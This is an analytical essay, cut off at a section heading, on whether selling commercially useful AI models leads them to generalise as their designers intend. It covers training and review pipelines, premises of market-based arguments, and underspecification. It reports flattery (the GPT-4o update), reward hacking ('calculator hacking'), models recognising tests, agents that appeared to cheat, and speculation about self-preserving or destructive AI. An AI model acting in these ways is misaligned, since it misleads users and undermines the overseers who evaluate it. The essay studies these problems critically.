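# Does selecting AI models for commercial usefulness make them generalise as intended?

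## How commercial models are trained, tested and chosen

Companies that sell AI build neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They train a network on examples and feedback, test it, sell the versions that perform well, and correct or replace the rest. Commercial selection is this whole process, in which a company keeps models according to how useful they are to customers. It tends to produce models that do well on whatever the company tests. It is less clear whether those models also do what their designers would have wanted in situations that nobody tested.

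Suppose a company sells an assistant that tidies shared folders by deleting redundant files. Its engineers test it on thousands of folders, and whenever two files are nearly identical, the newer one happens to be the one worth keeping. The assistant scores perfectly. Then a law firm buys it. In the firm's folders, the older file is often the signed contract, and the newer one is an unsigned copy that somebody opened and saved again by accident. The assistant deletes the signed contracts because it has always deleted the older of two nearly identical files, which in the tests was always the redundant one.

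### From text prediction to a product

Most of these systems are large language models, networks that take in text and produce text. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in passages from an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the network's weights to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

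OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually concrete public description of the later stages, covering how the company trains and reviews the models in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI published it because an update to the model GPT-4o had made it flatter users, and the company had withdrawn that update days earlier. Other developers probably follow a similar procedure, since Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the review steps standard practice.

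After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal assistant responses written by people or existing models. The training method is much the same as in pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and graders, which may be people, programs or other models, score them. The training program uses these scores, called the reward signal, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

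OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. Among the things it tries to score are whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each r is one signal and each w is the importance that the company gives it. Training then raises the average of R over the training prompts. The weights w (which are different from the weights inside the network) can change which answer gets the higher R. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74. With the same scores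 but weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70.

A release usually bundles many small changes to training. OpenAI tests the changes separately, combines them in one candidate model, and then reviews the candidate in several ways:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, conversation and so on. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness.
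- Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. The company's informal name for these spot checks is "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. In early 2025 they dealt mainly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help; OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, but mostly to follow progress.
- In a small trial, known as an A/B test, some users receive the candidate. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

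Lambert estimated that developers have hundreds of separate signals available before a release. Someone has to decide what to do when these conflict. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave more weight to good scores than to the unease of some expert testers.

Developers start correcting a model as soon as it is released. Within days of the release, OpenAI made its quickest fix by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before each conversation. Restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours. The company also promised to change its review so that deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when the user trial looked good.

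OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems). Internal deployment comes with alignment tests and close monitoring. Internal deployment matters here because a model can do consequential work inside the company before any customer has used it.

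In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that ordinary pre-release tests cover too few situations and over-represent difficult or hostile prompts, and that models can often recognise them as tests. Their new method takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. Graders then count the bad replies to forecast how often the candidate will misbehave after release.

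The forecasts were informative but not dependable. Among the types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 cases out of 13, compared with 7 for a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Most forecasts of the rate itself fell within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, on the measure that the researchers had fixed in advance, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It also badly underestimated one behaviour, "calculator hacking", a way of collecting reward that OpenAI did not want. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might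 remove.

### Three kinds of selection, and what informs each

"Selection" can refer to three different things in this process, and they run on different information.

Within a single training run, selection happens through gradient updates. A gradient measures how a small change to each weight would alter the score, and the training program uses it to adjust all the weights at once, over and over. No other form of selection reaches as deep into the network or repeats as often. But in reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the model wrote and did in the situations that training included. Two internal rules that lead to the same output get the same reward, so the folder assistant's rule about older files would have received the same score as the rule its designers intended. Behaviour that never occurs during training gets no reward or penalty.

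A company choosing among candidate models has more evidence to draw on. Its staff can compare test results, question a model for days, invent new situations, replay old conversations and watch a trial. They can also act on a suspicion that no score supports. They still miss whatever they did not think to measure and anything too rare to turn up. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's recent account of its alignment testing, fixed tests cover only known problems in chosen settings. AI agents that search for violations can find others, but their successes do not show how often those violations happen in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. In a product that writes 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that threshold would occur nearly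 3,000 times daily. Their replayed conversations also excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and every conversation with an attached file, so the sample would have missed a folder-tidying assistant at a law firm for several reasons.

Customers choose among finished products. Unlike anyone at the company, they see the model at work on their own problems, but they also weigh things that have little to do with intended behaviour. In Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, OpenAI's chief executive describes business customers as newly preoccupied with what they spend and what they get for it. Customers can punish an error only after noticing it, and the law firm may not look for a signed contract until there is a dispute. Harm to third parties may never reach the buyer. Customers also judge the whole product, including filters, monitoring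 and memory features, so a well-behaved product does not establish that the model would behave well without them.

Outsiders can add to what the company knows. According to Altman's account in Mint, OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 after US government testers reported problems, though it defended some of the behaviour they had queried. Independent researchers have usually had less evidence, because the most informative evidence comes from real use and, as OpenAI acknowledges, privacy generally keeps it inside the company that built the model. Their access is growing a little. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or evaluate AI systems, receive training data, unreleased versions of models and access to monitoring systems.

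All these observers can judge a model only on the distribution they see. A distribution is the range of situations a model meets and how often each occurs. Training, testing and real use have different distributions, and the one in real use changes as customers find new things to do with the product. A score is an average over the distribution it was measured on, so the folder assistant's perfect score was accurate only for folders in which the newer file was always the better one.

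### What "intended" means

To say that a model failed to do what its designers intended, we have to say where we find that intention. There are three plausible places.

Some AI companies have a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and its competitor Anthropic has a "constitution" with a similar role. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The stated reason was that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The Spec also contains a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer building on the model and a user want different things. Some rules are fixed, while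 others are defaults that users or developers may override.

OpenAI does not present the Spec as a description of how its current models behave. In its own compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why models may depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision of the text, training may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training can cover every situation. The fourth reason, which also troubled the law firm, is that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act on those reasons in a new situation.

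A second place to look for the designers' intention is the reward. The graders' scores change the weights, whatever the company has written in a document, so one could say that the designers intended whatever behaviour they rewarded. The third is the designers' own judgment, meaning what they would endorse if they were shown the particular case and the relevant facts.

These usually agree, but they differ in a slightly altered version of an example from the October 2026 Spec, which Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts. In the original, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline replies that it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. Under the Spec, the model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The altered version adds emails,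 available to the model, which show that the user is flying to a funeral.

A grader that checks only whether the fee disappeared would reward the model for telling the airline about the funeral without asking the user first. It would reward the model equally for inventing a funeral. A model that followed the published example exactly would report failure and ask about payment, and the user would lose $150 unnecessarily. The designers would surely want the model to tell the user that the exception seems to apply and ask whether to claim it.

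The Spec, read as a whole, arguably supports that third course too, since OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their letter. But to find the spirit of a rule in a case its writers never considered, one has to ask what they would have said. The published examples are of limited help here. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, which therefore teach little about hard cases.

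The reward is a worse guide to what the designers intended, because it makes failure nearly impossible to describe. If they intended whatever scored well, the folder assistant did what they intended when it deleted the contracts. From here on, intended generalisation therefore has the third meaning, which is doing what the designers would endorse, if they saw the case, in situations that nobody tested.

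This standard is hypothetical, and no instrument measures it. The designers may also disagree about cases the Spec leaves open, since dozens of people have written parts of it. The definition is therefore most useful where their verdict is clear, as with the contracts. It does not establish whether what a company's designers want is good for anyone else. It also does not justify a model acting on its own theory of what people would approve. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the Spec warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, as well as one that follows instructions only literally. Designers who hold that view would often endorse a model that stopped and asked.

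## The argument that selling useful models selects for intended behaviour

A folder assistant that deletes signed contracts is a bad product. Once the law firm discovers the loss, it will complain, switch to a competitor and perhaps sue, so the company that made the assistant has good commercial reasons to want the behaviour it intended. Several writers have argued from such reasons that AI sold in a competitive market will mostly do what its makers and buyers want. None of them states the whole argument in one place, and they lean on different parts of it. Assembled from their work, it has five premises:

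1. Buyers pay for systems that behave as intended.
2. The people who choose among models notice departures from intended behaviour.
3. The people who choose among models also bear the cost of those departures.
4. Selection reaches a disposition, a settled tendency to behave as intended, that holds in untested situations too.
5. Systems take on weightier tasks gradually, so failures appear while they are cheap and developers can still correct them.

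"The people who choose" are the company's staff and its customers. If premises 1 to 3 are true, these people have a motive to reject misbehaving models and enough information to do it, which would secure good behaviour wherever somebody checks. The argument needs premise 4 to reach intended generalisation, because nobody can reject a model for something it has not yet done. Premise 5 covers cases where selection leaves a model with the wrong disposition, such as the assistant's rule about older files. Gradual adoption should then expose the fault on a folder of lunch menus before anyone trusts the assistant with contracts.

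### How its defenders make the case

The economist Robin Hanson stated premises 1 to 3 most directly, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). Hanson thinks the most likely future is lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply competing AIs, and law and competition push suppliers to give customers more of what they want. Suppliers usually monitor and test their systems in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment that bad systems cause. So the "values" implicit in an AI's actions are roughly ones that its makers and customers have chosen. Ordinary use keeps revealing those values, and testers learn more by trying the system in unusual situations. Makers and customers mostly bear the harm from mistakes themselves, so both have reason to keep checking.

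Hanson accepts that AIs might act strangely in unfamiliar situations, or deceive people when they could get away with it. But so might human employees, and firms already cope by testing for deception and watching more closely when conditions change fast. In Hanson's view, the worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. Hanson also grants that an AI whose owners cannot easily follow its work might use its position for its own benefit. Hanson would limit these gains, which economists call agency rents, through incentives, as firms do with managers. This concession is awkward for premise 2, since one reason to buy a very capable AI is to get work done that nobody on the staff has the time or skill to check.

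Premise 5 comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that an organisation will not trust a system with consequential decisions until the system has done well at lesser ones. They imagine somebody telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it important work. Self-driving cars developed step by step. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better technology. Safety limited how far each round could expand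 on the last, and the process took more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since tried to define "doing well" more precisely. In February 2026, they and a co-author proposed that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Two agents may each complete 90% of their tasks, but an employer would trust them with very different work if one fails on the same 10% every time and the other on a different 10% each day. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI to take decades to integrate into the economy.

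Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on premise 4. They credit alignment training, which tries to make a model's own behaviour match what people want, with making language models fit to sell. But they look for the main protection outside the model, in audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes that stop a system when something goes wrong. They treat deception by a model as another engineering problem to work on during development and after release. Their position could therefore still be right even if trained dispositions often generalise badly, provided that the controls around the model work.

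Matthew Barnett's position is more vulnerable on this point. Barnett has argued that market forces and regulation will shape the values of future AI more than developers' personal values will, since companies that disregard their customers usually lose to companies that serve them. That argument explicitly assumed that developers would solve the technical problem of alignment, which is close to assuming premise 4. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends the assumption. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, were responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that training gives an AI motives that nobody can predict, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream.

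Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is a poor comparison, and write, "You do get what you train for." Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life, so it has only coarse control over motives. Training adjusts every weight in the network directly, which makes it more like the learning inside a brain. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

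The difference from evolution is real, but fine control over the weights does not establish premise 4. It does not help when the intended rule and a rival earn the same score, as they did for the folder assistant. The upbringing example has a similar gap. A child who learns that lending at interest is wrong will probably apply the lesson to a new kind of loan, but the child has a brain like the adults' and finds the same generalisations natural. How a neural network generalises depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. That bias may well favour the generalisations designers intend, but this has to be tested by experiment.

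Barnett and colleagues point out that every day, millions of people use AI in situations that its training data never contained, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This evidence bears directly on premise 4 because it concerns unfamiliar situations, but it covers only failures that a user would recognise, and is little guide to how often models depart from what was intended in smaller ways. On premise 5, they observe that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and credit this to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, observing problems and patching them. They see no sharp line after which this must stop working. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can still notice and correct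 faults.

### Selection against indifferent AI, and against destructive AI

Philosophers have debated a more extreme case, in which AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines how humanity might survive. One way is that extremely powerful systems have no goals that would lead them to destroy us. Such systems could be indifferent to us rather than benevolent. For example, an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left to explore space, would do us no harm.

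They doubt that things will go this way, partly because of what they call the equilibrium challenge. If a laboratory builds a very intelligent AI that immediately leaves the Earth and hurts nobody, the laboratory has nothing it can use, so its engineers try again to design an AI they can exploit. Indifferent AI would therefore not remain the norm, because it neither benefits its makers nor frightens them into stopping.

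In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc accepts that developers would select against indifference. But this makes destruction likely only if powerful AIs that are not indifferent would destroy humanity, and Svarc finds no good reason to believe that they would. Incentives seem to make this less likely, because if economic pressure steers developers away from AI that ignores them, it should steer them much more strongly away from AI that wants to destroy them, even as a means to something else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's published responses to critics address three of Svarc's other objections but not this one.

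Svarc is surely right about the motive. Hardly anyone wants to build, sell or buy an AI that would kill them, and the equilibrium challenge relies on something like premise 1, since it assumes that laboratories keep working until they have a system that serves them. But destructive aims are harder to detect than indifference. A laboratory that builds an indifferent AI finds out immediately, because the AI does no work, whereas it discovers destructive aims only if they affect something visible before they become dangerous. Markets usually punish failures after they happen, but no market would survive this one, so the incentive would have to work entirely through foresight. Svarc's reply therefore strengthens premises 1 and 3 but doesn't affect premises 2 and 4.

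Cappelen and colleagues add a reason to think commercial selection could itself be hazardous. AIs may live in hostile conditions, in which people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models, take the product of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for self-preservation would be more dangerous there than in a friendlier setting. This matters only if the AI has such a desire, and they claim it should lower the probability of successful alignment by just a few percentage points.

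### Do buyers pay for intended behaviour?

Much of the time, buyers plainly do want the behaviour that designers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of the growth in human control over AI, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. But premise 1 treats what the buyer wants and what the designers intended as the same thing, and they can differ. A traveller who tells ChatGPT to get an airline fee cancelled by any means might be delighted if it invented a funeral, but OpenAI forbids this. In this case demand works against the intended behaviour, and the model is kept to it by the company's own rule, backed by its fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The same goes for business customers. Cappelen and colleagues note that companies will want AI workers that promote their success, often at the expense of other companies. Hanson's version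 of the argument allows for this by giving law a role alongside competition, so that AIs have to be civil and lawful as well as useful.

Competition might also favour traits that no buyer asked for. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire the drives for self-preservation and dominance that are typical of evolved creatures. Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish traits as long as intelligent people do the selecting. They compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Boudry wrote about this again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), prompted by a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Müller,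 Szathmáry and Steels make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

Commercial selection today is a form of breeding, because companies decide which models to train further, copy and retire. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger, so their defence holds only while companies keep control of that selection. It also does not settle how well a breeder can tell docility from behaviour that only looks docile.

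A more damaging objection to premise 1 is that buyers pay for the appearance of intended behaviour. A customer sees and pays for an answer, a summary of finished work or a tidy folder. If making a report of success more convincing costs less than making success more frequent, a company under competitive pressure will be tempted by the cheaper improvement. It may do this without intending fraud, simply by training on customers' ratings, which cannot separate real success from a convincing report of it. Hanson admits that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but considers such cases rare.

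Defenders can reply that repeated use tends to expose faults. The law firm, for example, will eventually need to rely on one of its contracts. Buyers can also rely on specialists, as patients do with medicines they could not evaluate themselves, and a company's reputation can suffer from a fault that only a few experts can demonstrate. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update that had looked good in its user trial, which is some evidence that a company will act against its own favourable results. The reply is weaker the longer a failure takes to discover, so it is strong for a program that crashes and weak for advice whose effects take years to appear.

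Buyers may also know about a fault and put up with it. Commenters on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a blog post about an earlier version of Hanson's argument, debated this. One, apparently Hanson, wrote that nearly every business tracks its revenue in great detail and would quickly investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. Another, who had worked on software, replied that commercial programs are still full of bugs, because companies struggle to trace lost revenue to a particular fault, switching is expensive for customers, few products have more than a handful of rivals, and people care about more than bugs. This commenter added that companies closely watch their payment and registration pages, where mistakes directly affect income, but that monitoring elsewhere can be very patchy.

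That exchange weakens premise 1 but doesn't overturn it. Someone who keeps using a buggy program usually thinks it is worth having despite the bugs, and would pay more for a version without them. A defender of the market could say the same of a brilliant model that sometimes misreports what it has done. Buyers do want intended behaviour, but they weigh it against ability, speed and a low price. A more capable model can win customers from a better-behaved rival, and will keep winning them until its misbehaviour harms buyers more than its extra ability helps them.

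### Who pays when a model fails?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries that bear on premise 3. They find that commercial success correlated with safety among self-driving car companies. Waymo, which expanded cautiously and published much about its operations, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as test subjects, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the outcome was still open.

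In social media, market forces did not bring revenue into line with the public good, and regulators moved slowly. The algorithms that choose what each user sees are also a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Companies arguably gave safety too little attention in designing them, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on recommendations even more. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the contrast with self-driving cars chiefly by how easily people can trace a harm. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was and the company's reputation suffers at once, but even researchers disagree about the cause when a teenager who spends hours on a feed becomes depressed. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car nobody held manufacturers responsible for safety either.

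A little arithmetic brings out why tracing matters so much. Suppose that a fault does harm worth H a year and that removing it would cost the maker C. Society gains from the repair whenever H is greater than C. The maker, if it thinks only of money, compares C with its own expected loss:

expected loss = q × s × H

Let q be the chance that somebody traces the harm to the product, and s the share of a traced harm that the maker pays for through lost sales, damages or fines. Suppose the harm, H, is $10 million and the repair, C, costs $1 million. For a car company with q at 0.9 and s at 0.8, the expected loss, qsH, is $7.2 million, so the company repairs the fault. For a feed with q at 0.1 and s at 0.5, the expected loss is only $500,000, so the owner leaves the fault in place. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit of liability. Even if a court made the feed's owner pay in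 full for every traceable harm, raising s to 1, the expected loss would only equal the cost of the repair. Raising q would be more effective, for instance by requiring companies to keep records and open them to investigators.

Four car companies are a small sample. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the link between safety and success is causal, but much of their evidence is that Cruise fell behind after regulators took away its licence, which was not purely a market effect. The case supports premise 3 for markets in which harm is visible and an authority can remove an unsafe product. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The folder assistant is probably more like transport, since a log of deletions would show what happened. A chatbot that slightly worsens its users' judgment over several years would be more like social media.

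Harm to third parties is a further problem, and the argument's defenders disagree about how common it is. Hanson thinks competition rarely makes firms secretly cheat their customers or impose small harms on everyone, as with pollution. Narayanan and Kapoor say races to the bottom on safety are extremely common in the history of industry, and cite garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. In each, companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others because customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs. On this record, premise 3 is false of many unregulated markets, though law can often make it true.

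Both sides of that disagreement propose legal remedies. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require enough insurance to cover the claims. Narayanan and Kapoor would add standards, inspections and labelling. These measures suit harms that a company or its insurer could pay for. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one costs it nothing extra. If the harm is catastrophic enough, compensation helps no one. This is why Cappelen and colleagues describe developing powerful AI as a race whose participants do not bear the full risks they create. A company that stops loses the rewards, and its rivals continue to create the danger.

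Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this. A company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device could do enormous damage before market discipline took effect, and they treat that as an argument against letting power become so concentrated. They have also become more worried about whether governments will do their part. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology* (May 2026), they complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and they partly blame sclerosis in the American federal government. If premise 3 depends on regulators, it is less likely to hold when they are slow to act.

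### What evidence would decide the other premises

The evidence for premise 2, that the people who choose will notice, is mixed. In two cases people did notice faults, but only after release. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic, that seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The second case is Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved wildly in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

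Such cases cannot settle premise 2, because nobody can count the faults that remain unnoticed. A better test would start with a known number of faults. Researchers could train models to misbehave in particular ways, some frequent and obvious, others rare or easy to mistake for good work, and give them to professional testers and ordinary customers who did not know what to look for. The share of faults that each group found, and how long it took, would measure how far premise 2 holds. Outsiders would also need access to the records behind companies' claims. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. It disclosed that agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and that its staff had then added safeguards and started again. A buyer would have had no means of noticing the apparent cheating that Google's staff caught. Google did not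 release the final code or the logs, so, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out with three colleagues, nobody else could check whether the agents had copied existing software.

The useful experiments for premise 4 are those that separate the intended rule from its rivals. Researchers would take models that do equally well in testing and put them in situations where the intended rule and a rival lead to different actions, such as folders in which the older file is the valuable one. The models must still be competent there, or a failure would show only that the task was too hard. Premise 4 would gain support if models selected more strictly on tested behaviour also did better in these new situations, across many kinds of task. It would lose support if models with equally good test scores generalised in different ways, or all followed the same wrong rule. Barnett and colleagues accuse their opponents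 of fitting every observation to their theory after the fact. To avoid the same charge, defenders of the claim that you get what you train for should say in advance what a given kind of training will produce.

Testing premise 5 requires a record of past failures sorted by what was at stake. The premise would be well supported if each serious kind of failure had first appeared in a minor task, and if the fix had still worked in the next version of the model and after the model moved into more important work. The speed of adoption also matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor name it as a figure to watch. In 2025 they saw no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. However, the sepsis tool reached hospitals with its fault uncorrected, and AI companies now give new models important internal work before any customer has tried them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that someone who wants to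 do harm with AI can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt it.

Small tasks may also differ too much from large ones to reveal how an assistant will fail. An assistant that keeps the newer of two nearly identical files would be right when the files are lunch menus. It could tidy menus for years without a mistake and earn everyone's trust, then delete a signed contract at a law firm because the signed copy was older.

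## Why models with equal test scores can behave differently in use

Testing the folder assistant on lunch menus cannot reveal its fault, because the rule it follows and the rule its designers wanted both lead it to delete the menus. A test with thousands of cases can have the same weakness. If two models give nearly the same answers throughout the test, they get nearly the same score, and a company choosing by score has no reason to prefer either. Researchers call this underspecification, and it directly challenges premise 4, the claim that selection reaches a disposition that also holds in untested situations.

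### Two refund models with one score

Suppose a retailer wants a model to approve or refuse refund claims. The retailer normally refunds everything except clearance goods, which have their own category code and receipts marked "final sale". One candidate model reads the terms on the receipt, while the other ignores the receipt and refuses any claim with the clearance code. The retailer tries both on 10,000 old claims that its staff have already decided, and each model matches the staff about 90% of the time. The remaining decisions depended on things that neither model sees, such as whether the goods came back damaged. The models disagree on only 2 claims, where somebody had typed the wrong code.

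Those 2 claims can separate the scores by at most 0.02 percentage points. Any score from a sample also has a random error, and for accuracy p on n claims its usual size is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points, which is fifteen times the largest possible gap. The retailer could do a little better by comparing the models claim by claim, since both faced the same claims. But then it has only 2 claims to go on. Even if the receipt model was right on both, two equally good models would produce that result a quarter of the time.

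Now the retailer starts refunding clearance goods too, and prints the new terms on its receipts but leaves the codes unchanged. If clearance goods make up 30% of claims, the models now disagree on about 3,000 in every 10,000. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so if the receipt model is still 90% accurate, the code model's accuracy must fall to between 60% and 80%.

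The two disputed claims hardly affected the score, but they were the most useful in the test because anyone who had looked at them would have seen what the second model was relying on.

The formal statement comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let P be the distribution of cases used for training and testing, and let R_P(f) be the average error of a model f on that distribution. A training pipeline, meaning the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, is underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the lowest R_P. This does harm if two of those models, f₁ and f₂, come apart on some other distribution Q that the product will meet:

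|R_P(f₁) − R_P(f₂)| ≤ ε, but |R_Q(f₁) − R_Q(f₂)| is much larger than ε

Here ε is a gap too small for the company to detect or care about. In the refund example, the gap on P is at most 0.0002 and the gap on Q is between 0.1 and 0.3. A test of a million claims would probably have shown a difference between the two models, because it would have contained about 200 miscoded items. If nobody had ever mistyped a code, no test on old claims, however large, would have shown one.

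Underspecification also occurs in models that are not neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues show it in a textbook model of epidemics with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate that difference from early case counts but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well, and the forecaster cannot use that fit to choose between them. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 6% in the second.

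### How inductive bias settles the matter

When several models fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias. In simple cases, mathematicians know exactly what that bias is. For example, suppose a model adds up fixed features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and has more weights than there are training examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, but repeated gradient updates that start from zero arrive at the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. This preference for small weights comes entirely from the training method.

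D'Amour and colleagues analysed a model of this sort with random features. Two versions with different random features had indistinguishable error on ordinary data. Yet for either version, there was a small change to the inputs that roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's.

Nobody has an equally exact account of large networks, but according to *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), standard training tends to favour patterns that merely correlate with the right answer over those that cause it. The paper says this happens especially when the data are lopsided or the correlated pattern is simpler to learn. The preference for simpler patterns is called simplicity bias. It would probably favour a category code, which takes one of a few values, over a receipt, which has to be read. The code is then a shortcut feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what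 the designers meant the model to use. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) says that models that learn shortcuts usually do well on tests that resemble the training data and fail when the distribution shifts.

Larger models with broader training still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two models that take in both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the variety of shortcuts in the fine-tuning grew, both models improved on misleading images of kinds they had not been trained on. But both got worse on ordinary images, which suggests that they had been using shortcuts to get some of their correct answers.

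Engineers can alter a network's inductive bias, sometimes without meaning to. The learning rate, for instance, sets how far the weights move at each step, and engineers often choose it to make training fast and stable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that a high rate also makes a network less dependent on shortcuts.

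Simplicity bias helps designers when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data. We therefore cannot infer how often training produces an unintended rule by counting the unintended rules that would fit, though researchers disagree about how much such counting arguments are worth.

### Many models from one pipeline

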